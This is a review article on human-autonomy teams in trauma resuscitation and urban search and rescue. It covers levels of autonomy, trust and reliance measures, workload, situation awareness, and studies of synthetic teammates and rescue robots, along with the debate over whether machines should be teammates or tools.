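# Human-autonomy teams under time pressure in healthcare and disaster response

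## What these teams are and what time pressure does to them

In a human-autonomy team, people and at least one machine depend on each other to reach a shared goal, and the machine has its own role. The machine, or autonomous partner, can be software or a robot, and it chooses some of its own actions or messages. It might be a hospital cart that reminds a team about the next dose of a drug, or a robot that looks for survivors under rubble after an earthquake. Research on these teams goes by several names, including human-AI teaming and human-agent teamwork. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 empirical studies published between 2015 and 2025 and reports signs that since 2020 the field has moved from demonstrations in controlled settings towards applied work with higher stakes, including emergency response and healthcare. Most of the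 evidence still comes from laboratories and simulators, a limit that *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) also notes in the earlier literature.

### A resuscitation room and a collapsed building

About 600 injured children a year are treated in the resuscitation rooms of Children's National Hospital in Washington. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the work there. The ambulance crew may report the child's age, cause of injury, vital signs and consciousness score before arriving. A junior surgeon then checks the child's airway, breathing, circulation and mental state and looks for other injuries from head to toe, while nurses measure vital signs and place a line into a vein. Two doctors lead, one from surgery and one from emergency medicine. Trauma leaders typically stand at the foot of the bed and get much of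 their information by listening to others, such as the junior surgeon who felt the abdomen, the nurse who took the blood pressure and the paramedic who saw the scene of the accident. The leaders use these reports to decide whether the child needs blood or brain surgery. When Mastrianni and colleagues imitated the job in an online experiment, they played doctors a spoken report of about a minute and a half and gave them until 30 seconds after it ended to answer.

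The American Heart Association's *Adult Cardiac Arrest Algorithm* (2025) is a card that sets out the timetable for treating an adult whose heart has stopped. It divides the work into two-minute blocks of chest compressions. Between blocks, the team checks the heart rhythm and decides whether to give a shock. The team gives epinephrine (adrenaline) every three to five minutes, and a new person should take over compressions every two minutes, or sooner if the current one tires. Once the patient has a breathing tube, the team gives a breath every six seconds. The card also lists ten reversible causes, from low blood volume to a clot in the lungs, which call for different treatments. The team has to consider these causes during the same two-minute blocks.

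Teams searching a collapsed building have longer to save people. After the 1990 Philippine earthquake, survival among trapped people fell from 88% on the first day to 35% on the second, 9% on the third and zero from the fourth. But rescuers pulled newborn babies alive from a collapsed nursery ten days after the 1985 Mexico earthquake (Ceferino, Merino and colleagues, 2024, *Placing engineering in the earthquake response and the survival chain*). Rescue teams therefore look for survivable voids, which are spaces that stayed largely intact when the structure around them fell. According to OCHA's *INSARAG Guidelines* (2020), the United Nations' guidance for search and rescue teams, the chances of survival are higher where a person has room to crawl than where they can hardly move.

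In urban search and rescue, too, knowledge is spread across different people. Local people may know who was at home. *Urban Search and Rescue*, published by EMRA, an association of doctors training in emergency medicine, describes how a US task force divides the work. A search team locates casualties with dogs and equipment, a separate rescue team evaluates and stabilises the structure, and the task force leader has to fit both into the local chain of command. Someone must judge whether the damaged building will stay standing while a crew is inside, and Ceferino and colleagues note that teams sometimes make that judgement without a structural engineer. A robot can add a view from inside, but according to *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026), people in early deployments had trouble interpreting sensor data under pressure and keeping track of the wider situation.

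Time pressure means having less time than a person would take to decide or act with full care. A crew inside a building during an aftershock cannot delay the decision to get out. Rescuers choosing which building to enter can take minutes, perhaps an hour, before committing a crew for much longer, but they are also under time pressure if a proper survey of the walls would take a day.

### When a machine counts as a member of the team

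Hospitals and rescue services have used automatic equipment for decades without thinking of it as a colleague. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use the example of a pilot to distinguish automation from autonomy. The pilot sets heading and altitude on the autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, but would probably recoil if a drone replaced a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. In both cases the pilot's life depends on a machine that makes sophisticated decisions. The autopilot, their example of automation, does a fixed job that the pilot can easily check. With the drone, their example of autonomy, the pilot has to give up control and hope that it will respond well to events that nobody specified beforehand. Lyons and colleagues concede that the distinction depends partly on how the user sees the machine, since both run on algorithms.

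For a sharper line, researchers use a ten-level scale that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000.

| Level | What the machine does | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Manual control |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, narrows them down, or suggests one | Automation as a tool |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Partial autonomy |
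| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless a person objects within a limited time | Partial autonomy |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | High autonomy |
| 8–10 | Acts, and informs the person only on request, only if it selects to, or never | High autonomy |

A human-autonomy team must include a machine at level 5 or above, and its members must be interdependent, meaning that the machine does a distinct part of the work that affects what the others can do. An automatic door in the emergency department acts without approval, but people would not normally count it as part of the team.

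*Teammates Instead of Tools* illustrates these steps with a target-detection experiment in which each participant monitored four software agents. At level 4 an agent suggested whether an object was friendly, neutral or hostile, and the participant decided. At level 5 the agent marked the object itself, and the participant confirmed or changed the mark. At level 7 the mark stood unless the participant went back and changed it. The agents did much the same detection work throughout, but the levels differed in what happened when the participant did nothing. Up to level 5 the machine waits for a response, whereas from level 6 it goes ahead without one. This difference matters in an emergency, when people often do nothing because they are busy with something else.

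By this standard, the display that Mastrianni and colleagues tested is not a full team member. It recommended treatments and left everything else to the doctor, which puts it at level 4. But a doctor reading it still has to decide in seconds whether to follow its recommendations, and much of what researchers know about reliance comes from studies of systems like it.

Rating autonomy with a single number can also mislead. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) judges autonomy separately for each action. By this standard, space hardware that switches itself into a safe mode has high autonomy for that action, even if it leaves other actions to its operators, and a soldier who acts only on orders has low autonomy for the action ordered. Two hospital robots at "level 6" could differ in what the robot can sense and do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without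 input, and who approves, overrides and answers for it. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends describing each of these separately for clinical robots.

The level of autonomy can change during a job. In adaptive autonomy, the machine changes what it does or says according to the person's state or the situation, for instance by taking over routine tasks when a dispatcher has too many calls. Such shifts raise the question of who is in charge at a given moment. Meaningful human control means that people understand enough, and have enough time, to direct or stop the machine and answer for the result. Someone with three seconds to veto a machine's decision may be unable to do so in practice. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, argue that such control depends on when someone makes a decision and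 how long they have for it, as well as on who makes it.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude: a person expects the partner to help in an uncertain situation where its failure could harm them. Lyons and colleagues define it as a willingness to accept vulnerability in the expectation of a good outcome. Reliance is what the person does with the partner's advice or action. The two often occur together, but not always. In one experiment that Lyons and colleagues recount, participants complied with a drone's route planner twice as often once they could see the reason for a proposed route change, and the earlier correlation between their trust and their compliance disappeared. In an emergency, people can also comply for reasons other than trust, as when a nurse doubts an alarm but answers it because the protocol requires it.

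Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Chen and colleagues note that others have turned to heart-rate variability and brain activity, which can be measured without anyone stopping to fill in a form. But stress alters the same signals, so in an emergency they are weak evidence of how much someone trusts the machine.

Overreliance means following the partner when it is wrong, and the opposite error is ignoring it when it is right, so neither high trust nor high reliance is good in itself. Trust calibration means matching trust to how reliable the partner is in the current situation, which may differ from its average record. To observe either error, an experimenter has to know the right answers and arrange for the machine to get some of them wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians twelve recommendations each from a simulated AI, three of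 them deliberately incorrect. Ideal reliance would mean accepting the nine correct recommendations and rejecting the other three.

Where the decision is a quantity, such as a dose, researchers can measure reliance more finely. They ask for a first estimate, show the advice, ask for a final estimate and calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor first settles on a dose of 100 units, then sees a machine's recommendation of 300 and gives 150. The doctor has moved 50 of the 200 units toward the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 50/200, or 0.25. It would be 0 if the doctor had ignored the recommendation and 1 if the doctor had followed it exactly.

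The method was first used with human advisers and questions such as the year the Suez Canal opened. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* recounts how researchers later applied it to advice from AI, using the shift towards the advice as a behavioural measure of trust, though strictly it measures reliance. Its appeal is that it gives a position on a scale, whereas older methods recorded only "trusts" or "does not trust". *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 independent samples, so the measure has a long record, though mostly outside hospitals.

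Details of the calculation can change what a score means. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, in which people estimated flight distances between cities, uses absolute differences and resets every value above 1 to 1. Such values are rare (about 6% of cases in the literature) and occur when someone overshoots the advice. *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis* starts from the signed formula given above. If a doctor drops from 100 to 50 after hearing the advice of 300, the signed score is −0.25, which shows a move away from the advice, while the absolute score is 0.25, the same as for the doctor who went up to 150. The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because the divisor is zero.

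Emergency research faces a bigger difficulty because people in a resuscitation room seldom state a first estimate before they look at a screen, and many of their decisions (to transfuse or not, to enter or not) are yes-or-no choices with no partial shift to measure. The weight of advice also does not show whether the person was right to rely on the advice as much as they did. If the correct dose was 300, the doctor with a score of 0.25 relied on the machine too little, but if it was 100, the doctor should have kept the first estimate.

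### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the mental and physical demand of a task relative to what a person can give. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six items: mental demand, physical demand, time demand, effort, frustration and the person's own view of how well they performed. *Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025) used a version with seven-point scales. Its 84 participants, 39 of them with some clinical background, treated a manikin in groups of three or four and rated their workload after each five-minute procedure. They worked beside a robotic crash cart, a trolley of emergency supplies that could flash lights on its drawers and speak. A researcher behind the cart controlled its lights and voice from a tablet. This made it a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person behind the scenes operates a machine that participants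 may take to be autonomous. Such studies let researchers test how people respond to a machine partner before anyone can build it, but they don't show whether an autonomous version would time its actions as well as the human operator.

NASA-TLX is quick and familiar, but people complete it afterwards, from memory, so it can record that the last five minutes felt rushed but will miss the ten seconds in which a leader stopped hearing the reports. Team averages can also hide individual overload. Neerincx and colleagues point out that teams may report lower workload than individuals because they can divide the tasks, while time pressure can still overload one member.

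Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. The standard definition, by the psychologist Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (2025) applies these levels to search and rescue. A rescuer might see a fresh crack in a wall, understand that the load above has shifted, and foresee that the wall may give way in the next aftershock. A robot's camera can help the rescuer see the crack but still leave them to work out what it means and what may happen next.

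The direct way to measure situation awareness is to pause a simulation, hide the displays and ask people what is happening and what will happen next, then compare their answers with the facts. Two studies that the National Academies cite, by Crozier and colleagues (2015) and Coolen and colleagues (2019), used techniques of this type in trauma training and paediatric acute care. The direct method is limited to simulations because clinicians can't pause the care of a real patient. Indirect measures infer awareness from behaviour, such as how soon someone reacts to falling blood pressure. Workload and situation awareness should be measured separately because one can improve while the other worsens. The National Academies warn that more automation may ease workload under normal conditions while awareness tends to fall.

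### What time pressure does to one person

Time pressure changes how people take in information as well as how fast they act. In their literature review, Neerincx and colleagues report that attention narrows towards the most striking cues. In the resuscitation room, for example, the whole team may focus on a dramatic leg wound and overlook a less visible bleed in the abdomen. People also have fewer chances to combine what they know or to consult anyone. Stress adds to these effects because it impairs memory, reduces the number of alternatives people consider and makes them more committed to their first choice. It can set in when someone merely expects to run short of time.

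People in a hurry also rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, and on their memory of similar cases, whereas with more time they might compare the options one by one. Mastrianni and colleagues attribute emergency clinicians' heavy use of heuristics to time pressure, poor access to information and the many decisions they have to make. Earlier researchers had identified thirty ways heuristics fail in emergency medicine. One is confirmation bias, in which a doctor looks for evidence that supports the suspected diagnosis and neglects evidence against it. A "diagnostic timeout", a deliberate pause to reconsider, may help, but it takes time, which the team is short of.

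Psychologists describe a further change with models of evidence accumulation. In these models, a person gathers evidence bit by bit and chooses when the balance in favour of one option reaches a threshold. Under time pressure the threshold can drop, so the choice comes sooner and is more often wrong. Suppose a doctor must choose between two equally likely diagnoses. Each new finding independently points to the true one 70% of the time, and the doctor acts when one diagnosis is ahead by k findings. The chance of being right is then 1 / (1 + (0.3/0.7)^k). With a required lead of three, the doctor is right about 93% of the time and needs between six and seven findings on average. With a lead of two, accuracy is 84% and the average is between three and four findings. With a lead of one, the doctor acts on the first finding and accuracy is 70%.

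These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a lower threshold is not always a mistake. Going from a lead of two to a lead of three takes about three more findings and gains about eight percentage points. If each finding takes a minute and the patient is losing blood, it may be right to act on a lead of two. It is harder to know when waiting would still help. Experiments on time pressure and machine advice have examined the separate question of whether a machine's advice counts as one more finding or ends the search for evidence.

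### What it does to a group

Time pressure can also narrow a group's attention, even though several people can watch different things. Neerincx and colleagues explain this using the Attentional Focus Model, a theory of how groups behave under deadlines. As time runs short, members concentrate on a few cues that seem relevant to the task. They put more effort into finishing and agreeing, and less into weighing alternatives. This may do no harm in routine work, but in an unusual case the group can settle early on the wrong explanation, and members share less information because sharing it seems like a delay.

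During a resuscitation, a leader who depends on spoken reports will not learn of an odd reading that the nurse decides not to mention, and the nurse is less likely to mention it once everyone seems to agree that the problem is the head injury. A search team at a collapsed building faces the same risk over greater distances, and one of its sources of information may be a robot whose operator has no time to describe its images.

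### Why experts may do better than this suggests

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, cited by Neerincx and colleagues, argues that experts who work in volatile and uncertain settings develop heuristics that suit those settings and can outperform analytical methods. On this view, hurried judgement is not simply a worse version of careful judgement. This is plausible because, when information is patchy and changing, a method that weighs everything also weighs the errors, while a rule that uses a few good cues leaves out much of the noise. The cardiac arrest card works in a similar way. Its question about the rhythm has two answers, each with a next step that was worked out before the emergency.

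Neerincx and colleagues accept the point and conclude that the effect of time pressure depends on expertise as well as on the deadline. They drew on a reading of the literature and two workshops with experts, which do not establish how much expertise is enough. Experience also differs between the two settings. A trauma leader in a busy hospital sees many patients and often learns how they fared, whereas a rescuer may meet few collapsed buildings in a career, no two alike. Results from novices may not apply to either of them, and the participants in the three experiments on time pressure and AI advice that Mastrianni and colleagues discuss were not experts in the tasks they performed. An interruption from a partner that would help a beginner could do harm if it disrupted an expert's sound routine.

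### Three views of the machine's role

Researchers and practitioners disagree about what role the machine should have in these teams. One view is that it should be a teammate that shares the goal, keeps the others informed and adjusts to what they are doing. Another is that it should remain a tool, with people directing its work and answering for the result. A third is that it should be a delegate that makes certain decisions alone, because people would make them too late or less well.

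## The view that machines fail because they are poor teammates

Researchers who want the machine to be a teammate tend to attribute failures to what it does not do for the rest of the team. It may do its own job well but still hurt the team's performance because it shares information only when asked, does not anticipate what the others will need, and does not signal what it is about to do. These gaps matter more under time pressure because people have less time to ask questions.

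*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from aviation. When ice on the wings makes an aircraft lift unevenly, the automation can compensate without the crew seeing that it is doing so. The crew may learn of the problem only when the automation is near the limit of what it can correct, and then they have to take over late and unprepared. The automation flew the aircraft correctly up to that point, but it failed to warn the crew that it was approaching its limit.

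### What team members owe each other

Klein and colleagues derive four requirements for teamwork from how people work together. Team members agree, often without saying so, to pursue a shared goal and to warn the others if they have to drop out, an agreement Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. Members can also predict one another's actions, and they can redirect one another when conditions change. They maintain common ground (the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share) and repair it when it starts to fail.

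Technology can supply information without supplying common ground. During an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one staff member had noticed it, and called to check. A trauma leader faces the same problem when wondering whether the nurse has seen a warning on the monitor.

The four requirements become ten challenges for a machine. For example, it should warn people before it fails, show its intentions, notice when a colleague is in difficulty, and direct attention to what matters without flooding people with detail. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had earlier identified two basic needs: people must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily.

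Some of these demands conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's habits becomes harder to predict, so the operator may be reluctant to adapt to it. Signals also take time and effort to send and read. The usual engineering solution is an alarm that sounds when a reading crosses a threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold does not account for context, so the alarm tends to sound too often and too soon, or too rarely and too late.

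Studies of human teams give the view some support. Lyons and colleagues report that teams do better when members have shared mental models, meaning a similar understanding of the equipment, the task, each other's strengths and weaknesses, and who depends on whom. Strong teams also ask fewer questions, because members offer needed information before anyone asks. Researchers call this pushing information, and call asking for it pulling. A nurse who calls out a falling blood pressure is pushing information, and robotic crash carts that announce the next drug dose are meant to do the same. These studies do not show whether a machine that pushes information will help, since good teams may push information because they are already good.

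### Designing around interdependence

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turns the idea into a method for engineers. It defines capacity as everything someone needs to do a task alone, including knowledge, skills and time. If a robot can lift 50 pounds and the object weighs 80, the robot needs help, and this is called a hard dependence. In a soft dependence, the robot could manage alone, but the work would go better if a colleague warned it about a hazard or mentioned a delay. Johnson and colleagues have observed that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft dependencies, though they did not test this.

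The method's main tool is the interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks a task into steps and lists the capacities each step requires. They then list the possible ways to share the work, with one member performing the step and others supporting, and give each member a colour.

| Colour | Member performing the step | Member supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
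| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help for the step to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The colours show where cooperation is necessary or useful, and the designer uses them to work out what each member must be able to see, predict and direct. For example, a robot might steer around obstacles but sometimes misjudge whether it could drive over one. The robot is marked yellow for that judgement, and so is a person who could help. For this to work, the person has to see the obstacle, the person's answer has to change the robot's route, and the robot has to ask reliably before it goes ahead. A designer who simply assigned navigation to the robot would build none of these links.

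Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA set up to encourage robots for disaster response. Each team's operator remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot, which had to cross rough ground, drive a vehicle, and connect a hose and turn on a valve. Teams had 30 minutes for each attempt, and signals took at least half a second to travel. Johnson and colleagues' team came first of the 26 that qualified, with 52 points against 39 for the runner-up.

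The analysis changed their design for the hose task, for example. At first the engineers recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. This often failed because the robot could not check its grip and the operator no longer had a chance to. Next they let the operator watch the script one step at a time, but any failure still meant starting again. In the final version the operator could see the next step and change, repeat or skip it. Over the five hose runs in the contest, the team used about 50 scripts, and half ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator and robot recovered each time.

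The win is encouraging, but it does not show how much the method contributed. Nobody entered the same robot without the teamwork features, and the engineers had also worked hard on making it walk reliably. The operator paused the scripts about nine times per run to check on them. The 30-minute limit allowed this, but a team treating a cardiac arrest might not have time for such pauses.

### A synthetic pilot in a three-member crew

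A better test keeps the task the same and changes one member of the team. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) did this with crews who flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. A navigator sent the pilot information about the next target, the pilot and a photographer agreed on altitude and speed, and the photographer told the other two whether the picture was good. Everyone communicated by text chat. Each mission lasted up to 40 minutes and had 11 or 12 targets, and late information could leave the crew with less time at a target or without the photograph.

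Cooke and colleagues hold that a team's thinking takes place in its interactions, more than in what its members separately know. They therefore measure the timing of messages. If I is the time when the navigator passes on the information, N the time when pilot and photographer negotiate, and F the time when the photographer reports a good picture, then

coordination score = (F − I) / (F − N)

If the information arrives at minute 2, the negotiation takes place at minute 5 and the report comes at minute 6, the score is 4/1, or 4. A score below 1 means the crew negotiated before the information arrived. Researchers follow the score from target to target to see how stable a crew's coordination is.

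*The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, by Demir, McNeese and Cooke, describes an experiment in which the pilot was always human, but half of the crews were told that it was a synthetic agent and the other half that it was a person at a remote location. An early report by Cooke and Myers (2013), *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, said that crews ignored the supposed machine and wrote to it tersely. But in the fuller results, people who believed that the pilot was synthetic made more suggestions to their teammates, liked the pilot more, and reported less workload in the later missions. The stability of the coordination score did not differ reliably between the groups. The label alone can therefore change how people behave, and some of what happens in a crew with a real synthetic pilot may come from what people expect of it.

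Cooke and colleagues then tested a synthetic pilot, software that flew the drone and read and wrote chat messages without a hidden operator. They recruited 70 Arizona State University students for 30 crews, ten in each of three conditions. The pilot was the software, a student new to the task, or an experimenter who knew the task well and followed a script for requesting and sharing information at the right moments. Every crew flew five missions. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) also describes the comparison.

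| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The synthetic pilot's crews did about as well as the novices' crews on the overall crew score, and the 44-point gap between them could be due to chance. But the synthetic pilot's crews were less efficient at the targets, and their scores fell between the first mission and the last, while the expert's crews improved. The odds that a synthetic pilot's crew coped with a surprise, such as a new target in the middle of a mission, were about a seventh of the odds for an expert's crew. The novices' crews did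 not differ reliably from the synthetic pilot's on this measure.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with the synthetic pilot asked for information more than they volunteered it. The shortage of status updates and the repeated requests fit this conclusion. Questions about what others were doing are weaker evidence. They fell from 14.2 to 7.4 between the first and last missions in the novices' crews, which suggests that members learned to anticipate one another, but stayed between five and six in the synthetic pilot's crews. Those crews asked fewer of these questions than the others from the start, so they had less room to improve.

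Two comparisons best support the teamwork view. In 120 earlier test runs with simple software partners, the synthetic pilot scored 889, better than the average human pilot. With human partners it scored 608. It evidently flew well enough, but something went wrong when it had to work with people. In the second comparison, crews with the expert human pilot scored 60% higher than crews with a novice, although the other two members were newcomers in both cases. One member who shares and requests information at the right time can apparently raise a whole crew's score, though the expert was also better at flying, so coordination may not explain the whole gain.

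The synthetic pilot had other problems besides missing teamwork skills. In four missions it stopped interacting altogether, and the researchers estimated the missing scores statistically. It also struggled with ordinary English. The humans worked from message templates and were told in their instructions that the pilot would probably not recognise "haere" as the waypoint "H-area". Today's language models would cope with that typing error, so this software's communication failures are a poor guide to theirs. But knowing that the photographer will need an altitude in two minutes is a different skill from understanding a message, and we cannot tell from the experiment how well a current model would do that.

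### A rescue robot that begins with a remembered routine

Human crews build common ground by working together, but a rescuer may have to work with a robot for the first time during a disaster. In *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory*, Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx (2026) asked whether the robot could start with a routine from someone else's earlier teamwork.

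The study used a simulation in which one person and one virtual robot free a victim from under a pile of rocks. The robot can move large and small rocks. The person is weaker but better at predicting which removals will make other rocks fall on the victim. The pair try to finish quickly without causing further harm. After a practice round, they play eight rounds, and the later ones add a brown rock that can make the rescue impossible if the pair handle it badly.

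In earlier studies with this simulation, participants had recorded the routines that they noticed themselves and the robot falling into. Each record, or collaboration pattern, describes a situation and the actions that follow it. Kim and colleagues had 209 of these patterns and chose one in five steps:

1. They stored each pattern as a small network of linked items: the situation, each human action, each robot action, and the result of the round, including time taken, harm to the victim and whether the rescue succeeded.
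2. They trained a neural network to recognise what kind of item each one was, for example a first robot action or a second human action. This gave every item a list of numbers that reflected its content and its links to other items.
3. They averaged the numbers within each pattern, so that similar patterns had similar averages, and sorted the patterns into five groups.
4. They compared the groups and picked one with 38 patterns. It had the highest rescue rate, 42%, and its patterns were simple.
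5. They took the pattern closest to the centre of that group and loaded it into the robot's memory.

The neural network grouped similar patterns but did not predict which would help a new team. The researchers used their own judgement to choose the group. In the pattern they ended up with, when there is a large rock on top of the pile, the robot picks it up and drops it on the right side of the field. A person can read this short rule, change it or switch it off, which would be much harder if the robot had learned the same behaviour as a set of numerical weights.

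Twenty students then did the task online with the preloaded robot. They rescued the victim in 41.3% of rounds, compared with 25.7% without the memory, and took 283 seconds less on average. The difference was largest in the first round, where the success rate was 55% with the memory and zero without it.

The comparison is weaker than it appears from these figures. All 20 participants used the preloaded robot in all eight of their rounds, so none of the experiment's 160 rounds was without the memory. The results without it appear to come from an earlier study under otherwise identical conditions, whose percentages fit a group of about 21 people. Nobody randomly assigned participants to the two groups, so one group may simply have been better at the task. Kim and colleagues report an observed difference between rounds and do not formally compare participants. They also did not test a pattern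 chosen at random or by an expert, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether their way of choosing mattered.

The gain was also confined to the easier part of the task. Success averaged 67.5% with the memory and about 32% without it over the first four rounds, but 15% with it and 19% without it over the last four. Harm to the victim rose overall, from an average score of 422 to 513, and in the final round it more than doubled, from 535 to 1,190. Kim and colleagues think the extra harm came from rocks that fell when the robot removed large ones.

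This may not be better teamwork. The chosen pattern consists of two robot actions and no human ones, so it made the robot more independent. That suits a job that only the robot can do, and it frees the person for other work. But the person's special contribution was to foresee rock falls, and the pattern doesn't make the robot wait for a warning. An interdependence analysis would probably have identified the choice of rock as a step where the person could make the robot more reliable. The results fit two ideas equally well, that a team benefits from a ready-made routine and that the robot should do the heavy lifting alone until the situation becomes dangerous.

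### Six guidelines for planning

Neerincx and colleagues use the teammate view to advise people who plan such teams. They say a plan should set out who does what and when, and also how members will share information, hand over work and notice that the plan is failing. Their six guidelines come from the same review and workshops as their account of time pressure, and 21 international experts took part in one of the workshops.

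| Guideline | What the plan should include | Support they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Forecasts of events, busy periods and shortages, which members share early | A design textbook and research linking awareness of interdependence to better joint performance |
| Adaptive task allocation | Rules for moving work between people and machine as urgency changes | A test in a realistic command-and-control setting, which found gains in efficiency |
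| Prepared routines | Rules of thumb, cognitive aids, rehearsed "plays" and training with scenarios | Theories of expertise, design proposals and one software implementation |
| Adaptable informing and performing | Information in doses that suit a person's attention, and agreements about who reports what | Design proposals |
| Trust calibration | Prompts to question the machine's output, and explanations built into the work | Mostly frameworks and arguments, plus a study of nudges for users of generative AI |
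| Continuous monitoring | Briefings, debriefings and checks on performance, cooperation and people's condition | Reviews, design patterns and research on interdependence and trust |

Adaptive task allocation has the clearest experimental support of the six. Anticipation and trust calibration have some, though the study of nudges was not about emergency teams. The other three rest mainly on theory, design work and expert judgement. Neerincx and colleagues did not test the six together, and a team that adopted all of them would have to coordinate a good deal more.

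The two simulator experiments provide evidence on some of this advice. The results with the expert drone pilot, who asked for and supplied information at planned moments, support anticipation. The preloaded rescue robot in effect tested a prepared routine, which helped people new to the task but seems to have done harm once the brown rock changed the situation. Teams that plan routines therefore also need a way to notice when one no longer fits.

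### How much can a machine explain in an emergency?

Critics of the teammate view can reply that it requires more communication when people can absorb the least. *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* (Scali and Macredie, 2019) defines transparency as a machine's ability to make people aware of its goals, actions, reasoning and expectations, and describes why this is difficult under time pressure. People cannot listen or read any faster when time runs short, even though the machine can still calculate at full speed, so it has to compress what it tells them or leave some of it out.

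Suppose a search robot needs 20 seconds to describe each space where someone might have survived. If it finds six spaces in ten minutes, the descriptions take two of those minutes. If it finds 30, they take all ten, and the crew has no time to do anything but listen.

Scali and Macredie suggest that the machine should switch to a simpler shared mental model. In their example, a software navigator directs a human driver to a series of locations. When there are few locations, it gives the exact position of each and the order in which to visit them. When there are too many, it gives only the crowded areas of the map and the exact position of the next stop. The search robot could similarly name the most promising side of the building and one space to check first.

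This can work only if people have practised with both models beforehand and notice the switch. They also lose detail, which might include the one fact that mattered. Scali and Macredie offered this as an untested hypothesis. Their proposal also has the problem that Klein and colleagues saw with adaptive machines, because a partner that changes how it communicates in the busiest minutes is harder to predict.

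The objection applies more to explanations than to status updates. Explaining reasoning takes time, but the synthetic pilot's crews were short of status updates, which can be a few words long. A rescue robot could announce in two seconds that it is about to lift a large rock. Explaining why it predicts that the rest of the pile will hold might take a minute that the crew does not have, so the crew would need to agree before the mission on which rocks the robot may lift without asking.

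## The view that machines should stay tools under human direction

A crew narrows a robot's job when it agrees beforehand which rocks the robot may lift. Defenders of the tool view would narrow it further, to a small, predictable task under a human leader. They think the word "teammate" leads designers to build the wrong thing and users to expect too much of it. Part of their case comes from research on what happens to people when a machine takes over most of their work, which is older than the idea of a human-autonomy team.

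### The hardest moments and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, and they usually also have to take over when the automation fails. They therefore have little to do until something goes wrong, when the work is most difficult.

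Bainbridge gives several reasons why operators struggle when they take over from automation. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has watched the automation for years may be a beginner again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, and those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to learn it. Someone who must take over in seconds has to act on very little information. The fault may also require unusual actions, which take more skill than average.

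People also find it hard to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even though the designer may have brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

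The argument fits some kinds of emergency work better than others. If software set every infusion rate in a hospital for five years and then failed, a nurse might have to calculate one for the first time since training. A trauma leader who still examines, listens and decides in every case has lost much less practice.

### Supervisors lose track of the situation

Mica Endsley, who defined the three levels of situation awareness, has studied how supervising affects it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies rules taken from human experts. When the system failed, low awareness was associated with slower decisions. They concluded that people had most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from working things out to passively receiving results. The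 amount of control the operator kept made a large difference.

Endsley later described a general pattern, the automation conundrum, in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of what is happening and less likely to be able to take over. For example, if a search robot has judged 99 passages correctly, its operator has little reason to study the images from the hundredth.

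*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a review of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding the automation or working with it. These accidents show that trained professionals can lose track of what a machine is doing, with fatal results. The count leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident, so it cannot show whether automation made flying more dangerous overall.

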